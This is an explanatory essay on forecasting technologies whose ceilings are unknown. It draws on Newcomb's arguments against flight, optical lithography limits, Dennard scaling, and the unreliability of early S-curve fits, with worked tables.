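# Forecasting technologies whose upper limits are unknown

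## What it means for a technology to have no known ceiling

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and processes will be able to do, what they will cost, and when. It grew into a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a 2010 survey of the field, traces modern forecasting to a 1945 report for the Army Air Forces. The survey also divides the inputs to forecasts into statistics and expert opinion.

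Neither past performance nor expert judgment is much help in predicting where improvement will stop, because the record ends today and experts have no experience of levels that nobody has reached. Yet improvement has to stop somewhere. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore told a conference of chip engineers that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever" (*Keynote Transcript*, 2003). Every technology therefore has a ceiling, which is the highest level that a measure of its performance can reach, or the lowest that its cost can reach. For a forecaster, the ceiling is unknown when nobody can estimate it closely enough to tell whether progress will reach it within the forecast period.

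### Four kinds of ceiling

Some ceilings follow from physical law. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). Software also has mathematical limits. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a fair share of standard algorithms already match a proven lower bound on how running time must grow with the size of the problem.

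A forecaster can know a physical ceiling exactly and still get little use from it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimated that AI chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule and that Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹, three million times higher. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would take about 43 years to reach the limit, so it has almost no bearing on a ten-year forecast. The limit also applies only to computations that erase information, so it would not apply to a reversible computer, if anyone could build a practical one.

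A design ceiling applies only to one way of doing a job. A sailing ship, however refined, can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, but that limit doesn't apply to a steamship. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) takes the sailing-ship example from the management writer Richard Foster, but its own subject is optical lithography, the printing of chip patterns with light. Henderson found that lithography's ceiling was much less fixed than the sailing-ship example suggests. It depended on the lenses, the light-sensitive chemicals, and how much precision the machines' users could achieve themselves. All of these improved, while experts kept mistaking the current state of each for an absolute limit.

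Money and demand set economic ceilings. Moore said semiconductor revenue had grown about 14% a year over 35 years. When he plotted the industry's revenue against the world's total output, the lines crossed in 2017, when chips would have made up the entire economy. Buyers can also refuse a technically available improvement, as Moore did when he said "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop." Economic ceilings are hard to place because they depend on what people will pay for something they have not yet seen. Moore remembered thinking that a million-dollar machine would be too expensive for chipmakers, but by 2003 they were paying more than ten million for a single lithography tool.

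A measurement ceiling is a limit on what a test can record, such as the 100% that no score can exceed, however able the test-taker becomes. This matters most for AI, where developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The paper reports saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, more often in the older ones. If the best models cluster at a low score, it uses the term stagnation instead, because the scores of a new generation of models may spread out again. The paper's index does not cleanly separate the two cases. It is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score divided by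 the standard error of that gap, so it is high whenever the top scores cluster, even if they are low.

A technology stops improving when it reaches the lowest of its ceilings, and a flattening curve does not by itself show which ceiling that was. For example, Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its heat would have required awkward cooling, and manufacturers turned to putting several cores on one chip, as Markov recounts. Anyone tracking clock speed saw a ceiling, even though the number of transistors on a chip kept following its earlier trend.

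### Ceilings and thresholds

A threshold is the level a technology must reach to be useful. It hardly mattered for chips after the early years, because a chip with twice as many transistors is worth buying even if the next doubling never comes. A fusion plant that returns 90% of the energy it consumes is worthless as a power plant, though it may be a great success as an experiment. A technology below its threshold can improve for decades, still far from its ceiling, without earning money to fund further development.

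Asking whether a technology is possible means asking whether its ceiling lies above its threshold. Before 1903, people disagreed about this for flight. In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine able to carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force", and that even then it would carry only its owner. Others had concluded from watching birds that people could fly too. In 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution that human flight was "possible and practicable", a matter of knowledge and skill; *Information, Please*, a page of an online museum about the brothers, prints the letter. He held a minority view. In a 1909 deposition, which Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* excerpts, he recalled that people used flight as "the standard of impossibility".

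Nobody doubted that chips could improve. Transistors improve largely by shrinking, and the spacing of atoms limits this to about one device per nanometre, according to Markov. But it was unknown how close manufacturers could get to that limit at a price buyers would accept, and Moore admitted to several wrong guesses.

For DNA sequencing, the reading of the chemical letters in a genome, the unknown limit was how low the price could go. Any given method has a minimum cost because it uses up chemicals and machine time, but a different method may use far less of both.

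Fusion power would come from forcing light atomic nuclei together, as happens in the sun. The threshold for producing net energy is textbook physics. In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay that way, for a reactor to give out more energy than it takes in. No one yet knows which machine can exceed that threshold by enough to run a power station, or what it will take to build one.

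### Exponential growth, S-curves and hindcasts

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. In 1965 Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would grow from about 60 to about 60,000 in ten years. That means doubling every year, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. On an ordinary graph, most of that decade looks flat, because after five years the count is 1,920, about 3% of the final count. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios take up equal distances. The steps from 60 to 600, from 600 to 6,000 and from 6,000 to 60,000 are all the same height, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Extending that line is the simplest form of trend extrapolation.

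The slope is easiest to grasp as a doubling time, or for a falling cost a halving time. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a good approximation when growth is slow, so that something growing 7% a year doubles in about ten years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, and the rates they estimated cover an enormous range. Converted into yearly percentages and halving times, five of them look like this:

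| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

A logarithmic scale has no zero, and a cost can keep halving without ever reaching zero. Knowing that costs can't be negative therefore doesn't give a forecaster a useful lower limit.

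An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. Take one that starts at 1, nearly doubles with each step at first, and has its ceiling at 100. After three steps it stands at 7.5, compared with 8 for a pure exponential. After seven steps it stands at 56 against 128, and after ten at 91 against 1,024. Growth per step is fastest around the inflection point, at 50, and then shrinks. Forecasters would find the two curves hard to tell apart in the first three steps, because real data scatter by far more than the difference between 7.5 and 8. As an entry on the forum LessWrong notes, an exponential looks just like the early part of an S-curve.

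Researchers can test a forecasting method without waiting decades by running a hindcast. They give the method only the data available at some past date, then compare its forecast with what followed. Suppose a component cost $100 in 2000 and $59 in 2005, a fall of 10% a year. Extending the trend gives $35 for 2010. If the real price in 2010 was $45, it was 29% above the forecast. Farmer and Lafond did this from every feasible starting year for 53 technologies, producing 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

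Hindcasts are difficult to keep completely free of hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement in them. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so their results apply to technologies that did turn out to improve. Even so, their test is stricter than most in the literature. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for studies of trend extrapolation and read 327 of them in full. Only 25 met their conditions, which included checking forecasts against held-back data.

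### When a forecast has held up

A forecast can be right about the level, meaning how good or how cheap something will be in a given year, or about the date it reaches a given level. On a steady trend, the halving time converts an error in one into an error in the other. In the example above, the component would have reached $45 in the second half of 2007 if it had followed the trend, so the 29% miss on price is also a delay of nearly two and a half years. Being wrong by a factor of two would mean being wrong by ten months for DNA sequencing at its average pace, and by 35 years for milk. A large error in level can therefore be minor for a fast technology but serious for a slow one, and a score that counts only level or only date will make some methods look better than they are. Where there is a threshold to cross, as with fusion, people usually want to know the date.

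A forecaster may also get the growth rate right and the level wrong. In 1975 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for another five years, then every two years. The slowdown came immediately instead. He had the new growth rate "pretty close", in his words, but on those figures his forecast for 1980 was between five and six times too high.

A forecast should also be honest about its likely error. Farmer and Lafond argue that a single number is of limited value unless it is very accurate, and can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. Their own forecast for solar modules instead gives a probability of roughly 5% that the price in 2030 will be at or above its 2013 level. No single outcome can prove such a forecast wrong, since events with a 5% chance do happen, so testing it takes many forecasts. If someone gives 20 ranges meant to hold nine times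 in ten, about 18 should contain the true value, and if only ten do, the ranges were too narrow. Ranges can also be too wide, since one from a dollar to a million dollars will nearly always contain the true value but is too vague to be useful.

In the National Academies' survey, the preferred test is instead whether the forecast led to a better decision than people would have made without it. Planners can reasonably want this, but it is hard to score because nobody observes the decision people would otherwise have made. Forecasts of ceilings can also be self-fulfilling. Henderson cites work by Clayton Christensen on disk drives, in which companies that expected a component to reach its limit moved their money to competing technologies and so brought about the stagnation they had predicted. Such a forecast scores well on level and date even though the ceiling may never have existed.

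## Arguing for a limit from physics

Anyone who derives a limit from physics combines a law that engineers cannot change with a description of the machine they are expected to build. The law might describe how weight grows with size, or how light spreads when it passes through a lens. The description covers shape, materials, operating speed and more, and much of it usually goes unstated. The resulting limit holds only as long as engineers keep to the machine described, although the certainty of the law makes the limit look certain too. In early aviation and chipmaking, engineers repeatedly departed from the machine described, though one limit in chipmaking did hold.

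### Newcomb's flying machine

In 1901 Simon Newcomb claimed that flight would have to wait for a new metal or a new force, and he based the claim on simple geometry. He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. Making the parts thinner would save weight but weaken the machine. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would be the first to fly. He saw the same rule in nature, where most flying animals are small insects and the largest, the condor, is much lighter than a man.

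He developed the argument in a magazine, the *Independent*, on 22 October 1903, the date that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) gives with an extract. Most of the article reappeared in a book of essays, Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). There he imagines a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. A copy twice as large in every direction might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. To put numbers on this, suppose the original weighs 1 gram and its wings can hold up 5 grams:

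| Size | Wings can hold up | Machine weighs | Left for the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 g | 1 g | 4 g |
| 2 | 20 g | 8 g | 12 g |
| 3 | 45 g | 27 g | 18 g |
| 4 | 80 g | 64 g | 16 g |
| 5 | 125 g | 125 g | 0 g |

The load peaks a little above three times the original size and falls to zero at five times. In general, a machine whose wings can hold up *N* times its own weight can lift only itself once it is *N* times as large. The largest load it can carry at any smaller size is 4*N*³/27 times the weight of the original. For that load to reach 70 kg, the 1-gram original would have to hold up 78 times its own weight. Newcomb gave no such figure, but he doubted that a machine of any size could support a person.

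Newcomb's geometry is correct, but his comparison also holds the airspeed fixed. At a given wing angle, lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large in every dimension needs to fly only 41% faster to carry its extra weight. The watch-case machine, enlarged a hundred times in every dimension, would weigh a tonne and need ten times the speed. If the original flew at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the large one would have to fly at 15, about the speed of a car in town. Newcomb knew that speed helped, and in the same essay he estimated that a flat plate ten feet square could bear a man at no more than a few hundred feet per second. But he could not see how such a machine would land, writing, "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." An aeroplane lands while it is still moving, so it never has to stop in the air.

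Newcomb also assumed a fixed design, though he partly recognized the problem with this. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could multiply small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb called this "quite true" and agreed that his law compared only machines "on the same model throughout". This concession undermined most of his conclusion, since nobody who hoped to carry a man was planning to do it by enlarging a tiny model.

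The metal he had asked for in 1901 shows how committed he was to one way of building a wing. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres and weighs about 1.1 tonnes, which is close to his limit, but no metal that thin is nearly stiff enough. The Wright brothers got stiffness from shape instead. They stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires, so most of the structure's depth was air.

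Newcomb asked whether a machine could fly by "the power of electricity or steam", a list of engines that was out of date. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in Paris with a petrol-driven airship, flying out three and a half miles and back in half an hour, according to a 1904 article by the engineer Octave Chanute, reprinted by Today in Science History. The Wrights' difficulty in 1901 was bad data. According to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, two years of experiments convinced them that the published tables of air pressure on wings were useless for designing an aeroplane. They built a small wind tunnel and tested more than a hundred surfaces over the winter of 1901–02.

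In the essay Newcomb nevertheless concluded that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry men long distances through the air. He thought he had shown this as conclusively as anyone can show a physical fact. The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the *Independent* article, using wood, cloth, wire and petrol. Newcomb kept this conclusion in his 1906 book. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in The Dominion, reported that he still did not think anyone had made real practical progress. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's conclusion.

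George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, reached much the same verdict in 1901 without using geometry. He argued from the record that no other field had received so much inventive effort with so little return as flight. As a commercial matter, he wrote, "man is to-day no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2012). A long run of failures is fair evidence that a problem is hard, but much weaker evidence of a ceiling, because attempts made without a light engine or reliable wing data reveal little about attempts made with them.

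Wilbur Wright thought in 1899 that human flight was possible, but by 1901 he had become pessimistic about when it would happen. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, printed in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he admitted telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later, and he said the shock had made him avoid predictions ever since. He may have known more about the problem than anyone alive, so his mistake suggests that even people who are right about what is possible can be wrong about when it will happen.

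### Printing chips with light

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a light-sensitive coating, the resist. The finest line they can print follows a short formula:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the quality of the lens and the chemistry of the resist. In Henderson's reconstruction, industry experts in 1977 set *k*₁ at 1.0 and the numerical aperture at 0.167. For the 436-nanometre (nm) light that machines then used, the formula gives a finest line of 2.6 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). For 240 nm, about the shortest wavelength they thought practical, it gives 1.44 microns. That was the supposed limit of printing with light, and the industry spoke of a limit at about one micron.

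The figure of 0.167 came from depth of focus. A lens with a higher numerical aperture stays in focus over a smaller depth, which makes it harder to keep the surface of the silicon sharp. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture², and chipmakers of the time wanted it to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. With *k*₁ at 1, dividing the depth by the feature size cancels the wavelength and leaves 0.5 / numerical aperture, which is at least 3 only if the numerical aperture is 0.167 or lower. The experts therefore got the optics right, but one of their inputs was what customers happened to need. During the 1980s chipmakers learned to work with less depth, lens makers more than doubled the numerical aperture, and better resists helped to bring *k*₁ down to 0.8 in production. With those changes, even the old 436 nm light could print features of about 0.8 microns.

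Companies spent heavily on alternatives because of the predicted limit. According to Henderson, IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into printing with X-rays, which have a far shorter wavelength. Others backed electron beams, which the engineer Fabian Pease says had drawn a 10 nm feature as early as 1963. Neither method replaced optical printing, and Pease's lesson is that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one, which finer resolution alone did not achieve. By 2008 lithographers were joking that the death of optical printing is always seven years away, according to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*.

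Manufacturers were preparing for lines of 0.18 microns when Gordon Moore addressed a lithography conference in 1995. "I have no idea what will happen beyond 0.18 microns," he said in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). He saw no way for conventional optics to go further, because almost everything absorbs light of a short enough wavelength. He admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micron, a limit that manufacturers had since passed, but he thought that this time the materials would force a change of direction.

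The table shows the formula's results for the machines before and after his speech. The last four rows use a *k*₁ of 0.25, the lowest value that optics allows for a regular pattern of lines printed in one exposure. Working machines have a somewhat higher *k*₁.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | *k*₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed in 1977 | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,610 nm |
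| Predicted end of optical printing | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 nm |
| Mercury lamp, lens of the late 1980s | 436 nm | 0.43 | 0.8 | 810 nm |
| The same lens with ultraviolet light | 365 nm | 0.43 | 0.8 | 680 nm |
| Laser, lens in air | 193 nm | 0.93 | 0.25 | 52 nm |
| Laser, lens in water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.25 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.25 | 10 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, larger mirrors | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.25 | 6 nm |

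Advances in lenses and lasers took the industry from 180 nm to below 40 nm, which Moore had not thought possible. The most instructive step was replacing the air between lens and wafer with water. For geometric reasons, a lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, however good its glass. Water bends light more strongly than air and raises the maximum to about 1.44.

Chipmakers also found a way around the lower limit on *k*₁. The limit applies to the spacing of lines printed in a single exposure, so they print half the lines in one pass and the rest between them in another, which halves the spacing to about 18 nm. The extra passes cost money, and a commentator in Semiconductor Digest thought Moore's law had been close to ending ever since the industry began to need them.

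Textbook versions of the limit can mislead in the same way. McKenzie (2023), in *Physics World*, uses 0.61 in place of *k*₁ and concludes that nobody can project a feature smaller than about half the wavelength. With a factor of 0.61, the limit for 193 nm light and the best lens in air is 127 nm. Chipmakers have used the same light to print lines less than a third as wide by shaping the illumination and the mask and by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

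Moore was right that materials would eventually force a change, though the change came long after 0.18 microns. Byte's *The Limits of Computing* (1998) had explained that below about 0.1 microns chipmakers would need X-rays, which nobody could focus to shrink the image of the mask. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, is almost an X-ray, and glass absorbs it. The Dutch company ASML built machines that work in a vacuum and use very flat mirrors instead of lenses. One pass on these machines can replace three or four on older ones, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*.

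ASML rates its standard version at 13 nm, about a fourteenth of the smallest width Moore could foresee. The state of the art at the start of 2026 was the "2 nm" chip, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had begun producing in volume with such machines at the end of 2025. The name is a marketing label, since neighbouring transistor gates in these chips are still nearly 50 nm apart, by McKenzie's figures. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes a lithography conference where researchers proposed still shorter wavelengths and even beams of helium atoms, though much of the supporting equipment had yet to be invented.

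In 1995, Moore also worried that money might matter as much as physics, because plants already under construction would cost over two billion dollars each. That worry has held up better than his view of optics, since TSMC's 2 nm factory was priced at 33 billion dollars.

### The limit that did bind

Some researchers asked how small a transistor could be if lithography were no obstacle. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls a current between two others. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the current. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), Hoeneisen and Mead found that two failures set the minimum size. The insulator breaks down if it is too thin for the voltage across it, and current leaks between the other two terminals if they are too close together.

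These limits lasted longer than the one-micron wall because they did not depend on any particular printing machine. They still assumed a certain kind of transistor, and manufacturers later changed the insulator and raised the channel into a fin that the gate could wrap around. But Hoeneisen and Mead also listed heat as a limit on how fast the transistors could switch or how densely they could be packed in several kinds of circuit, and this limit depended less on the transistor's design.

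For thirty years chipmakers avoided the heat problem by following IBM's rules for shrinking transistors, known as Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalls that the rules started from the idea that a smaller transistor would be just as reliable if the electric fields inside it stayed the same. Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen worked out the rules and their limitations within days.

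To keep the field constant, the voltage has to fall in step with the dimensions. Suppose that both shrink to 0.7 of their old values. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Each also holds less charge and switches about 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, or 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, which is about half. Twice as many transistors at half the power each give off the same heat as before. If the voltage cannot fall, the result is very different:

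| After one round of shrinking to 0.7 | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

Three such rounds at a fixed voltage would multiply the heat a chip produces per unit of area by eight. Even if designers left the clock speed alone, that heat would rise by about 40% a round.

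The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A chip that runs on a lower supply voltage needs transistors that turn on at a lower gate voltage, but lowering this turn-on voltage lets more current through when the transistor is supposed to be off. Steve Furber, who designed the original ARM chip, told *Byte* that leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the turn-on voltage. A cut of 0.3 volts is five such steps, so it multiplies leakage by 100,000. The 60 millivolts come from the random thermal motion of electrons and equal (*kT*/*q*) ln 10 at room temperature, where *kT* is the same quantity as in Landauer's limit and *q* is the charge of an electron. This expression doesn't depend on the transistor's size or how it was printed.

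*Byte* therefore predicted that the supply voltage would bottom out at about 1 volt, and it did. For the following decade, the article also forecast a chip with features just below 0.1 microns, over 100 million transistors and a clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second. Features shrank far below that size, and in 2023 McKenzie reported processors with more than 10 billion transistors. Clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, but at 3 to 4 GHz. The article was accurate about voltage, which was tied to thermal physics, but did badly on the quantities tied to the printing methods of the day. Although an order of magnitude is a loose standard for a ten-year forecast, its author was pleased to have met it when reposting the article in 2011.

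The chip industry's own roadmap first underestimated clock speeds and then overestimated them. According to *Byte*, the edition current in 1998 suggested that growth in clock speeds would slow at around 1 GHz by 2010. Chips passed 1 GHz in 2000. The 2001 edition projected 6.7 GHz for 2007 and 11.5 GHz for 2010, when ordinary desktop processors ran at about 3.5 GHz. Within a few years, the forecast for 2010 had gone from about a third of the actual speed to about three times that speed. The leakage argument was in print throughout. The 2001 edition came out during a rapid rise in clock speeds, and Intel cancelled its 4 GHz processor only three years afterwards. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 GHz, but only in short bursts.

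### Every design or only the present one

Newcomb's essay on flight contains another claim of impossibility, and this one has held. He warned inventors against trying to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known substance would withstand the pressure outside. More than a century later, nobody has flown one. To float, the shell must weigh less than the air it displaces, which limits the ratio of its wall thickness to its radius. The pressure at which a thin sphere buckles depends on the same ratio. Size therefore cancels out, and whether the shell can float without buckling depends only on the material's stiffness divided by the square of its density, which even for diamond is less than a quarter of what is needed.

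The balloon argument rests on no better physics than the aeroplane argument, but a designer can change more without escaping its conclusion. An aeroplane builder could escape Newcomb's bound by flying faster, adding a wing or changing the bracing. Changing the hollow balloon's size or speed does not help. Its builder would need a different sort of wall, perhaps two thin skins with a light core between them, which does avoid the limit on paper.

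A forecaster can apply the same test to any limit by listing its premises and crossing out each one that a new design could change. For optical printing, that removes the wavelength, the lens, the depth of focus, the value of *k*₁ and the single exposure, leaving only the size of atoms and the speed of light. Moore said he could see no way around these two obstacles, although he had found that other walls "keep receding" (quoted by McKenzie). For clock speed, changing the transistor's size, shape or insulator, or the machine that prints it, does not change the 60-millivolt figure. To beat that figure, a designer must run the chip very cold or find a switch that works on another principle. Physicists know of such switches, but none was ready to replace the ordinary transistor when the voltage stopped falling.

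The hard part for the forecaster is thinking of changes nobody has yet tried. Even the lithography experts of 1977 treated the best existing lenses as the best possible. It may be easier to estimate how soon a known alternative could be ready, and a limit on the present design still matters if every replacement is decades away. The one-micron forecast failed even by that test, because the existing design kept improving.

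It is hard to tell from the famous cases how often such arguments fail, because people collect failed predictions for amusement. Websites of curiosities and quotations still repeat Newcomb's argument about the aeroplane and Melville's about birds, but hardly anyone repeats the correct warning about the hollow balloon. A fair count would need every limit that scientists published at a given time, including the unremarkable ones that held.

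James Meindl, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, analysed the limits on silicon chips at five levels: fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. His analysis came closer than most to sorting limits by how many designs they cover. In 2001 he concluded that the laws of physics left room for "20 more years of exponential progress" if engineers were clever enough to use it, SpaceNews reported. Transistor counts kept growing for those 20 years, but clock speeds stalled within the first five.

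## Fitting an S-curve and estimating the ceiling from data

Forecasters who cannot derive a technology's ceiling from physics can estimate one from past progress. The usual method is to assume that progress follows an S-curve, fit one to the data so far, and read off the level at which it flattens. The fitted curve often matches the data very closely, but until growth has slowed considerably, a close match provides almost no evidence about the ceiling.

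### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the date of the inflection point, when *y* is half of *L*. The function solves a differential equation, which gives the speed of growth at each moment:

d*y*/d*t* = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

The first part, *k* × *y*, would produce exponential growth on its own. The bracket damps that growth. It starts near 1 and shrinks to 0 as *y* approaches the ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a forum post, explains the damping with an epidemic. Once half the population has caught the disease, half the people an infected person meets have already caught it, so each case leads to new ones at half the original rate.

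The ceiling affects growth only through *y*/*L*, which is tiny at first. Suppose two technologies have the same early growth, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. If pure exponential growth would have taken both to a level *x*, each actually stands at *x* / (1 + *x*/*L*):

| Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2% |
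| 5 | 4.76 | 4.98 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.09 | 9.90 | 8% |
| 20 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 15% |
| 50 | 33.3 | 47.6 | 30% |
| 100 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 45% |

When the exponential reaches 10, an ordinary measurement error of 10% is larger than the gap between the two curves, although one ceiling is ten times the other. In practice the ceilings are even harder to tell apart, because the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. If the second technology grows 3.4% more slowly than the first (say, 29% a year instead of 30%) and starts from almost the same level, the two curves can meet at both ends of the range from 1 to 10 and never be more than about 2% apart in between.

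Enough measurements with independent errors would separate even these two curves if both are logistic, but they may not be. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves whose damping term stays at exactly 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling. Below that level every curve in the family is a pure exponential, so even unlimited perfect data from below 50 would not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000.

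That family is a mathematical convenience, but real growth can behave similarly. The first buyers of a new product are often enthusiasts, whose purchases are weak evidence of how many other people will ever want it. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. They ran it with two sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

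### How much of the curve is enough

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and compared each fitted ceiling with the true one. It gives a rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis later restated the rule with 95% confidence and mentioned 40,000 fits, in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), so the exact figures deserve little weight.

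The study also produced tables for other cases. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) applied these tables to data running up to early 2018. At 95% confidence, the error in the ceiling was 2.8% for American oil from conventional wells, whose fitted curve was 85% complete, and 30% for oil from fracking, whose curve was 30% complete.

This 30% error estimate is circular, because a forecaster must already know the ceiling to know that the data cover 30% of the curve, and the ceiling is what the fit is supposed to find. If the fitted ceiling is far too low, the data will seem to cover much more of the curve than they do, and the table will give a small error. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (Tátrai and Várallyay, 2020) used a test with the same flaw early in the pandemic. The test marked a forecast as unreliable if its final case count was more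 than three times the current one, so a forecast could pass simply by being much too low.

With less than half the curve, fitting may fail altogether. John D. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little noise, and asked a standard program to recover the ceiling. He meant to do this 1,000 times for each stretch of the curve:

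| Data run up to | Level reached there | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the inflection point | 0.12 | Program found no answer |
| The inflection point | 0.50 | Program found no answer |
| Two time units later | 0.88 | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| Three time units later | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Adding more points from the same stretch of the curve did not fix the failures. One reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 points from the early stretch with a different statistical method, which estimated the growth rate to within about 10% but left the ceiling poorly determined. Cook's test is harsh on early data because his noise had the same absolute size everywhere, so at the start of the curve it was several times larger than the quantity he was measuring.

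*A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), used noise that shrinks along with the quantity and still found large errors. Wagenvoort ran 10,000 simulations for each stage of growth, giving the forecaster 50 observations each time. With only 5% of the curve visible, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, even though the fitting method suited the noise. The more common method, least squares on the raw data, had a better median of 0.7, but a quarter of its estimates were below 0.2 times the true ceiling and another quarter were above 20 times it. Estimates tended to be too low until 30 to 40% of the curve was visible.

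### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Modis warns that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed" by the fitting procedure. Noise makes this worse, since a dip in the last few points looks like the start of a slowdown. In a simulated epidemic by Sandberg and colleagues, fits made before the inflection point kept placing it close to the day of the forecast. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so these fits put the ceiling at about twice the current level. A forecaster who refits the curve every year may therefore predict each time that growth is about to slow.

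Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. This is a sensible correction to the usual mistake, but it isn't a safe rule, because least squares sometimes produces ceilings many times too high. They also say that the advice reverses if damping sets in early and strongly, and early data rarely show whether it will.

Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times, with different weights on recent points, and keep the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. He used this method to forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later his figure was 18% too low. He replied to critics that this was within the margin of error in his tables, which is true, but it also shows how wide that margin is.

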